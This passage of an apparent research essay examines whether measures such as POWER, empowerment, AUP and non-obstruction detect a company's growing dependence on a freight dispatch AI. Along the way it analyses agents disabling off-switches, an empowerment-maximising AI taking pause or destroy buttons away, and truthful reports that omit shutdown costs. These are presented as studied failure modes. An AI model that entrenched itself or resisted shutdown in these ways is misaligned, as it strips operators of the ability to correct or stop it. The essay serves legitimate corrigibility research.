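A measure can include the operator and still miss dependence if its time horizon ends before the operator has to decide whether to shut the system down. In Salge and colleagues' example of a maze, an agent's five-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach in five moves, so a door six moves away doesn't increase it, however many squares lie behind the door.

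Suppose each period is a month and the dispatch AI's only warning comes n months from now. With a discount factor of 0.9, raising k from 2 to 8 increases the value of staying on by 6 × 0.9ⁿ. If the AI has no choices to make before the warning, the same change increases its POWER by 0.233 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Empowerment is usually calculated over a fixed number of future steps, which is 24 in the table.

| Months until the warning | Rise in POWER | Rise in the value of staying on | Rise in 24-month empowerment (bits) |
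|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0 |

With a discount of 0.9 a month, an AI could make itself almost irreplaceable and incur hardly any penalty if the warning is five years away. That discount might suit an AI that plans next week's routes, but dependence takes longer to matter. With a discount of 0.99, a warning five years away would raise the value of staying on by 32.8 out of a possible 100.

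Ji and colleagues replace empowerment's fixed number of steps with a random stopping time, and the discount sets its average length. This makes the sharp cut-off gradual, though the designer still has to choose the timescale. Empowerment is also harder to compute over longer horizons. An agent with five possible actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 60 million billion sequences of 24 steps, so a designer would need to approximate it.

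### Changes that people make themselves

Suppose the dispatch AI plans routes well every day for a year. The dispatchers have little to do and leave one by one, and the office staff convert the old records because nobody reads them any more. On any given day, none of them would change their plans if the AI sat idle until the next morning. The value of staying on is therefore the same whether or not the AI works that day, so the AUP penalty is 0 every day, even though k rises from 2 to 8.

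This happens because AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline. They chose it partly so that the agent would not treat every human reaction to it as damage to prevent. Coming to rely on the agent is one such reaction.

Other baselines would register the change but create other problems. An agent could compare the present with the day it was installed. It would then be penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as several dispatchers retiring in the same spring, and would have a reason to stop them from retiring. Or it could compare the present with a world in which it had never acted. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so after collecting the reward, the robot puts the vase back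 on the belt to avoid a penalty. A dispatch AI with that baseline might reduce its penalty by training new dispatchers, which the company would welcome, or by planning routes badly enough that the company would hardly miss it.

Nayebi's baseline is a world in which nothing changes while the AI acts. The dispatchers' departure would then count against the AI, but by the same amount whatever the AI did that day, so it would have no reason to act differently.

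POWER and empowerment describe the AI's situation, so both would be higher at the end of the year no matter who caused the change. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* also defines power-seeking, by comparing actions according to the POWER of the states they lead to. On each day of that year, working leads to no more POWER than sitting idle, yet the AI's POWER rises from 0.58 to 0.81 over the year. By the paper's own definitions, then, the AI has gained power without seeking it. People who disagree about the freight company may each be right, one side that the AI gained power and the other that it didn't seek it.

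### Disabling the switch a step later

Looking only one step ahead can also make AUP's penalty too small when an agent tampers with its off-switch. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is staying on. Disabling the switch immediately has a value of 1/(1 − γ), because the agent then runs for ever. They put the value of doing nothing at γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. If AUP instead compared disabling the switch with shutting down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount of 0.996 used in their experiments.

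This is because Q assumes the agent will do whatever best serves the auxiliary goal from the next step onwards. If it can still disable the switch later, doing so now makes little difference to what it could achieve. The same is true of the record format. The penalty of 5.4 assumed that the dispatch AI could move the records only now. If it could also move them next period, just before the warning, doing nothing now would be worth 8.2 as well and the penalty would be 0. (It is 0 here, not 1, because the dispatch AI receives reward for the period in which it waits.) Much of what makes a system hard to replace is small changes that could be made later, so one-step AUP would seldom penalise them.

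The remedy is for the agent to look further ahead. It predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. If the dispatch AI moves the records and then waits, the probability that it is still running after the warning is 0.8, compared with 0.2 if it only waits. Running for ever from that point is worth 10, so the expected values are 8 and 2. The penalty is the difference, 6, or 5.4 discounted back to the present. To calculate this correctly, however, the AI has to predict what a manager will decide, possibly years in advance.

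### The Correction experiment

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid. In one called Correction, an indicator turned yellow one step before shutdown and red at shutdown. The agent could prevent shutdown by touching the off-switch within two steps, and it had no other way to reach its goal in time. The best result was therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task. The agents had 30 auxiliary goals that assigned random values to states, so no one had told them that off-switches mattered.

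| Agent | What is different about it | Left the switch alone |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | Looks several steps ahead and compares with inaction from now on | Yes |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Yes |
| Model-free AUP | Looks only one step ahead | No |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the initial state | No |
| Decrease AUP | Penalises only losses of ability | No |
| Relative reachability | An earlier method that penalises only losing access to states | No |
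| Standard | No penalty | No |

The model-free and starting-state agents did leave the switch alone when λ was above 1. But at that setting the model-free agent never reached its goal in any game, so this hardly counts as a success. Inaction AUP passed Correction but put the vase back on the conveyor belt in another game. Only the full version of AUP passed all five games.

These results are good evidence that the design choices matter, at least in tiny worlds that the agents could predict perfectly. They are less relevant to dependence, because shutdown in Correction happens automatically, with no operator who would lose anything by it, so an agent can stay on only by interfering with the switch.

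Later studies did not fill this gap. Turner showed in his thesis that AUP also reduces side effects in much larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. He wrote that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. In 2025, Hudson tested a different method in another gridworld, where an agent had to cross tiles that were 90% likely to shut it down and could press buttons to disable the tiles.

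Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied a penalty of this kind to language-model agents. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, and penalised actions whose scores differed from those of a cautious default. After each step, they made the agent more cautious if it had done something unacceptable and slightly less cautious otherwise. In code-editing tasks and text-based games, violation rates came close to the targets they had set. Their method would register dependence only if one of the overseers looked for it, for example by estimating how long a stranger would need to take over the work. Such a check seems easier to arrange than asking an agent to forecast its own survival.

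### The same reading for a useful system

Even if a designer gets the operator, the horizon and the baseline right, all these measures have the opposite fault of registering usefulness as if it were dependence. They depend on k only through q, which also rises when a system becomes more useful. The improved dispatch AI earned the company 18 million dollars a year and created no dependence, but it also had a shutdown cost of 8.

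| | k | q | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Value of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI, dispatchers still there | 2 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Original AI, after the dispatchers leave and the records move | 8 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Improved AI, dispatchers still there | 8 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Improved AI, with a rival system that would earn 17 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

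An AI under AUP would face the same penalty of 5.4 for learning to plan much better routes as for making the records unreadable. It might choose the unreadable format if that earned more reward. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) observes that AUP and similar methods measure what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, and do not measure what people are able to do. The AI's position is identical in the second and third rows, but the company would earn 4 million after a shutdown in one case and 10 million in the other.

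Empowerment also tends to rise with usefulness in practice. Song and colleagues estimated the effective empowerment of four language models, all since superseded, as they carried out tasks on copies of websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with more empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation across all the sites was only 0.39, partly because one model kept leaving the copies for real websites, which increased its empowerment without helping it with its task. The researchers wanted a measure of ability that needs no list of goals, so they welcomed the correlation, but it means that a developer who penalised empowerment would often be penalising competence.

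In one of their tests, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page to log in. The estimated empowerment of typing valid details averaged 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative even though true empowerment cannot.) A monitor could use a jump like this to flag when an agent gains access to something, but dependence that builds up over a year of ordinary work may produce no jump.

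A defender of these measures can reply that a cap on an AI's power is worth having whatever the source of that power. At k = 8, the freight company tolerates the same amount of harm whether the AI is excellent or merely entrenched. If the AI's goals turn out to be bad, the reason it was still running makes little difference to the victims. *Conservative Agency* reports that other researchers had considered penalising empowerment for a similar reason, since an agent with more control over the world tends to have larger side effects. The paper objected that empowerment depends too much on how the designer describes the agent's actions. Splitting each of the dispatch AI's eight plans into two that differ trivially but visibly would raise its empowerment from 3q bits to 4q.

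The reply seems right for a system that could do catastrophic harm, where an operator might reasonably give up a lot of usefulness to keep q low. For a dispatch AI, that seems too much usefulness to give up. Capping k at 5 would have ruled out half of the improvement from $12 million to $18 million. Under that cap, the company could have an AI that delivers $5 million of value and creates no dependence, or one that delivers $2 million and creates $3 million of dependence. POWER, empowerment and AUP give no reason to prefer the first, so the company would have to work out the difference from its own accounts.

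A cap on power can limit usefulness less severely if the operator has good alternatives. In the last row of the table, the improved AI earns the company 18 million dollars a year, but a rival system could earn 17 million. The shutdown cost is then only 1 million dollars a year, and the AI's POWER, its empowerment and the value it would place on staying on are all lower than before it improved.

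## Whether measures of human control register dependence

POWER, empowerment and AUP give the entrenched dispatch AI and the improved one the same scores because they measure only the AI's position. A measure of what people can still do might score the two differently.

### Non-obstruction

Alexander Turner, who helped to develop POWER and AUP, proposed a property called non-obstruction in 2020. An AI is non-obstructive if turning it on does not reduce people's ability to achieve any goal in a chosen set. Let G be the set of goals. V_P(on) is how well people would do at goal P if they pursued it with the AI turned on, and V_P(off) is how well they would do with it off. The condition is

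V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in G.

Both values depend on how capable people are, and the first also depends on what the AI would do, regardless of its intentions. A dispatch AI that sent every truck by motorway, whatever the company asked for, would obstruct a company that wanted to serve remote villages but not one that only wanted speed.

Turner uses non-obstruction to explain why people want corrigible AI. Nobody can write down everything they want, so people need an AI that would be acceptable for many of the goals they might turn out to have. Being able to correct the AI is one way to get that. Turner offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI systems, not as a target for training them.

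For the dispatch AI, the result depends on what "off" means.

| Millions of dollars a year | At first | After the dispatchers leave and the records move |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over never having adopted the AI | 2 | 2 |
| Gain over switching it off now | 2 | 8 |

Turner's condition concerns the decision to turn an AI on, so the first row reflects the more natural reading. On that reading, the AI passes by the same margin in both periods, so the margin doesn't reflect the company's dependence. In the second row, the AI passes by a wider margin as the company's alternatives disappear. If a shutdown would leave the company with nothing, the gain would be 12.

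Counting the years that bring a warning helps only a little. If warnings come one year in ten, the company's average gain over never having adopted the AI is 1.82 million dollars a year when k is 2 and 1.52 million when k is 8. A dependence of 6 million therefore appears as a loss of 0.3 million. (These and the other results for the freight company are illustrative.)

The first reading registers dependence much better if G includes the goal of earning as much as possible *without* the AI from next year onwards. A company that had never adopted the AI would earn 10 million dollars. A company that had adopted it would also earn 10 million at first, but only 4 million after the records move. The AI then obstructs this goal by 6 million dollars, which is exactly the size of the dependence. For this goal, non-obstruction is the same requirement as caution with the neutral level set at 10 million.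 Turner excludes goals that any AI would obstruct, such as the goal that nobody ever turns one on. The goal of earning without the AI isn't excluded, because the dispatch AI did not obstruct it until the company became dependent.

Carey and Everitt use the second reading. They require that the person would do at least as well as if the AI had shut down, even if the person changed their mind. They prove that an AI meets this requirement, for every change of mind that leaves the person vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An AI that would disobey even in a rare situation fails, because one can always imagine a person for whom that single lapse would outweigh everything else the AI did for them. The theorem partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

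The theorem leaves out caution, because an AI can do better than a shutdown by making the shutdown worse. When k is 2, the freight company can expect to do $0.2 million better after a warning than if it simply shut the AI down, and this difference grows to $3.2 million when k is 8.

### What "off" should mean

Soon after Turner published his proposal, readers questioned its "off" case. One pointed out that people who left this AI off might turn on a very similar one instead, and another if that failed, so the comparison might never include a world without such an AI. Turner replied that the comparison needs some common sense, and that he would imagine what people could achieve by their own efforts, perhaps within a month.

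A month is too short to reveal the freight company's dependence, because its dispatchers would still be working there. The reader's point also applies to ordinary products. Suppose the company would otherwise have bought a rival's dispatch AI, lost its dispatchers anyway, and been able to earn only 4 without AI. Then this AI doesn't count as obstructing the company, even when measured against the goal of operating without AI. Every supplier could truthfully say that its customers would otherwise have become dependent on a competitor's AI, even as the whole industry lost the ability to dispatch trucks without AI.

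Another reader objected that people left to themselves make mistakes and might commit too early to a narrow aim. A non-obstructive AI would have to let them do as well at that aim as they would have alone. It could not accept a tiny loss on one goal for a large gain on all the others, and it might have to withhold useful information if sharing it would lead to such a loss. Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and the two agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. For example, the AI might have to preserve at least 98% of what people could have achieved without it. For the freight company, that would allow a loss of up to $200,000 a year. If the company could earn only $4 million instead of $10 million, it would keep just 40%, so the measure would still register the dependence.

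### The manager's empowerment

Empowerment can be calculated for the manager as well as the AI. After a warning, the manager can keep the AI running or switch it off, and the two choices have visibly different results, so the manager's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit whether k is 2 or 8. What the manager loses by switching the AI off doesn't change this figure, because empowerment depends only on whether someone could tell from the result which choice the manager made.

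A fuller list might have three options: run the trucks with the AI, dispatch them by hand, or suspend deliveries. That gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment. If the last people who could assign trucks by hand left and nobody could replace them, only two options would remain and empowerment would fall to 1 bit. Empowerment falls when an option disappears, but not when it only becomes more expensive.

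Some versions of empowerment do include costs. Salge and colleagues explain that when an agent's actions can vary continuously, the calculation needs a limit on their strength. Otherwise the agent could space its actions so far apart that noise no longer mattered, and its empowerment would be infinite. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gives each action a cost and the agent a budget, and excludes any sequence of actions that exceeds the budget. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures cost in joules and describes a curve of empowerment against available energy.

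Both ideas also apply to money. Suppose the company has 5 million dollars in reserve and cannot spend more than that on a shutdown. Alternatively, suppose it can spend any amount on a single shutdown but no more than 1 million per warning on average. In the second case, if a shutdown costs 8 million (k = 8), the company can switch the AI off after only one warning in eight, so an observer learns less from its choice, which is nearly always to leave the AI running.

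| Manager's empowerment (bits) | k = 2 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs ignored | 1 | 1 |
| At most 5 million for any one shutdown | 1 | 0 |
| At most 1 million per warning on average | 1 | 0.54 |

With a fixed reserve, the measure drops from 1 to 0 when k passes 5, while with a limit on average spending it falls gradually. But both versions depend only on k, so the improved AI that created no dependence would also score 0 with the reserve and 0.54 with the spending limit.

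### Recent measures of human empowerment

Most of the recent work on empowering people does not use costs of this kind. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes only the predictable parts of a program, so that the programmer can concentrate on the important design decisions. It learns from the longest continuations to which another model assigns a high enough probability. Predictable code may also be easier for someone else to take over, but the objective does not include how well the programmer would manage without the assistant.

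*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that helps one person can reduce a bystander's influence over what happens next. At the freight company, the manager might benefit from the dispatch AI while the dispatchers lose their say over the routes. That loss of control is different from the rising cost of a shutdown.

*Who's in Charge?* measures disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants. It analyses each transcript separately for privacy reasons, and it counts outcomes, such as someone acting against their own values, rather than changes in what people can do. A company could lose all its dispatchers without any conversation counting as disempowerment.

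A measure can reflect costs indirectly if it counts the goals that people can attain. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In their model, people plan as if the AI will do the worst thing that its commitments allow. The dispatch AI could therefore increase the manager's power by committing to export the records whenever the manager asks.

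Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives a similar measure from a list of desirable properties. Let C_g be the probability that a person who pursued goal g would attain it, reduced for any delay. Their power in bits is

log₂ Σ C_g².

The sum covers all the goals the person might have. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options, so a goal the person would attain half the time counts a quarter as much as a certain one. If they can attain any of n goals with certainty, they have log₂ n bits.

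Suppose the freight company's possible goals are to earn at least $1 million a year, at least $2 million, and so on, with each goal having one version with the AI and one without it. The table leaves out the reduction for delay, which would be the same in every row.

| | Goals within reach with the AI | Goals within reach without it | Company's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI, dispatchers still there | 12 | 10 | 4.46 |
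| Original AI, after the dispatchers leave and the records move | 12 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Improved AI, dispatchers still there | 18 | 10 | 4.81 |
| Improved AI, after the dispatchers leave and the records move | 18 | 4 | 4.46 |

Dependence lowers the company's power and usefulness raises it, which is a clear improvement on the measures of the AI's power. But the two effects can cancel out, which is why the first and last rows have the same total. The result also depends on how the evaluator describes the goals. If the only goals were to operate with the AI and to operate without it, the company would have 1 bit in every row.

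### When an AI protects people from losing it

An AI that tried to increase human power by this measure might interfere with its own shutdown. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* analyses an AI that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A person has y bits of power while the AI is running and x bits while it is not, not counting any power the buttons give them. In each period the person pauses the AI with probability p if they can. In most cases the AI disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would make the person's loss of power permanent.

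The pause button is a closer decision. Having it gives the person one more bit of power, since they can choose whether to pause the AI, but they lose y − x bits for as long as the AI is paused. If x and y are large and the AI gives the future nearly as much weight as the present, it prefers enabling the pause button to disabling both buttons when, roughly,

p(y − x) < 1.

With a gap of 10 bits, the AI accepts a person who would pause it in up to about one period in ten. With a gap of 20 bits, the limit falls to about one in twenty. So the more people rely on the AI, the more readily it takes the pause button away from them to increase their power. The paper notes that the AI does this only when it increases human power as the paper measures it. It leaves open whether that makes the behaviour undesirable.

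It seems undesirable in the case that matters most. The model includes no harm that a pause might prevent, so it leaves out the main reason for having the button. It also holds p fixed, whereas a manager would pause the AI less often as pausing became more expensive, which would give the AI less reason to disable the button. Even so, an AI whose objective registers dependence can respond by preventing shutdown instead of reducing the dependence.

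The paper suggests, but does not test, a remedy in which the designer makes the AI plan as if it might stop working at any moment. The dispatch AI would then have to consider a future in which the company could reach only 10 goals, or only 4 if the records had moved. That drop from 3.32 bits to 2 would give the AI a reason to keep the records readable.

### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi tries to guarantee human control by giving an AI five separate objectives in a strict order of priority. The last column of the table shows how each objective would apply if the dispatch AI asked the manager for permission to move the records.

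| Objective, from highest priority to lowest | What it rewards | Moving the records |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for a person's approval before acting | Allowed, because the AI asks first |
| Switch-access preservation | Leaving the chance that the off-switch works unchanged | Allowed |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | Allowed, even if the AI doesn't mention the cost of replacing it |
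| Low impact | Leaving a list of other quantities unchanged | Depends on the list |
| Task | Doing the job well | Encouraged, because planning is faster |

The AI maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives, with weights α₁ to α₅ that decrease down the list. They must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

Here the task score lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest low-impact penalty that can occur. If B is 1 and c is 0.05, the weights could be 64, 50, 42, 41 and 1. The task can change the total by at most 2, while even the smallest impact penalty lowers it by 41 × 0.05 = 2.05, so no improvement in the AI's work can make up for a breach of a higher objective.

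For switch-access preservation, Nayebi counts the switch as working if the AI would shut down when it waits for a person's decision and the person says "off". A working switch therefore fully satisfies the objective even if using it would bankrupt the company.

The February 2026 version of the paper adds an example of a quantity for the low-impact list. This is the chance that the AI is shut down within a set number of steps, given whatever behaviour by people or the environment makes shutdown most likely. If pressing the switch would certainly work, this chance stays at 1 even when no sensible manager would press it.

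Deference lets the manager refuse the new format, which is useful if they know what they are being asked to approve. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information. The AI could accurately report that the format speeds up planning without mentioning its effect on the cost of a shutdown.

The low-impact objective can close this gap if the designer lists the right quantity. Suppose one of ten quantities is what the company would earn after a shutdown, as a share of the 12 million dollars it earns now. Moving the records lowers this share from 10/12 to 4/12, a fall of 0.5, and the average change across the ten is 0.05. With the weights above, the AI would not move the records, however much money the new format would save.

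That is stricter than the company would want, since a valuable enough format is worth adopting despite the dependence. Like AUP, the objective would also discourage the AI from undoing the dependence, for example by training new dispatchers.

The penalty would still miss dependence that people create themselves. The 2026 version of the paper replaces its fixed baseline with the one used in attainable utility preservation (AUP), in which the AI does nothing for one step. A resignation that would happen anyway therefore adds nothing to the penalty.

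Nayebi addresses gradual loss of control with a "control meter", L, which runs from 0 to 1. Each action raises L by an amount the designer sets according to how risky the action is, and the AI may not choose an action it expects to raise L by more than doing nothing would. A designer who rated the new record format as risky could therefore block it. Nayebi also suggests that the value of a shutdown could shrink in proportion to 1 − L. If L reached 0.6, a shutdown once worth 10 million dollars would be worth 4 million, as it is for the freight company.

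The meter depends on somebody rating each action correctly, and the 2025 paper's guarantee for it is weak. The paper proves that if the AI follows the other rules, the chance of L passing a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). By this formula, the chance of L passing 0.5 within 100 rounds is at most 99.9%.

### Comparing the measures

The table puts these measures beside caution and the measures of the AI's power.

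| Measure | What it compares | Registers dependence? | Separates it from value delivered? | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER and the AI's empowerment | What the AI could bring about at different times | Yes, if the model includes the operator's decision | No | A forecast of that decision |
| AUP | The AI's prospects after acting and after doing nothing | Sometimes | No | The same forecast, far enough ahead |
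| Caution | The result of a shutdown and a neutral level | Yes, if the neutral level stays fixed | Yes | Results after a shutdown and an agreed neutral level |
| Non-obstruction, compared with never adopting the AI | What people can achieve in each case | Fully only if the goals include doing without the AI | Yes, for that goal | An estimate of how people would have done without the AI |
| Non-obstruction, compared with a shutdown now | What people can achieve in each case | It counts in the AI's favour | No | Results with the AI and after a shutdown |
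| The operator's empowerment | The options that lead to different results | Only when an option disappears | Yes, for lost options | A list of options and how reliably each works |
| Power as attainable goals | The goals people can attain at different times | Yes, if the goals specify how well things go | No, because the two can cancel out | The chance of attaining each goal |
| Switch-access preservation | The chance that the switch works after acting and after doing nothing | No | No | Tests of the switch |

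The measures that most clearly separate dependence from value delivered need an estimate of N, what the company would have earned had it never adopted the AI. N is easy to estimate in the first year, when the previous year's accounts are a good guide. After five years, fuel prices and competitors will have changed, and 10 million dollars may no longer be the right figure. The company could look at similar firms that still dispatch by hand, but there may be none left.

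S, what the company would earn after a shutdown, is easier to keep up to date because the company can estimate it from practice shutdowns. Even without knowing N, an evaluator who had measured S every year since the AI arrived would see it fall from 10 to 4. If the rest of the business had stayed much the same, the most likely explanation would be that the company had lost its ability to manage without the AI.
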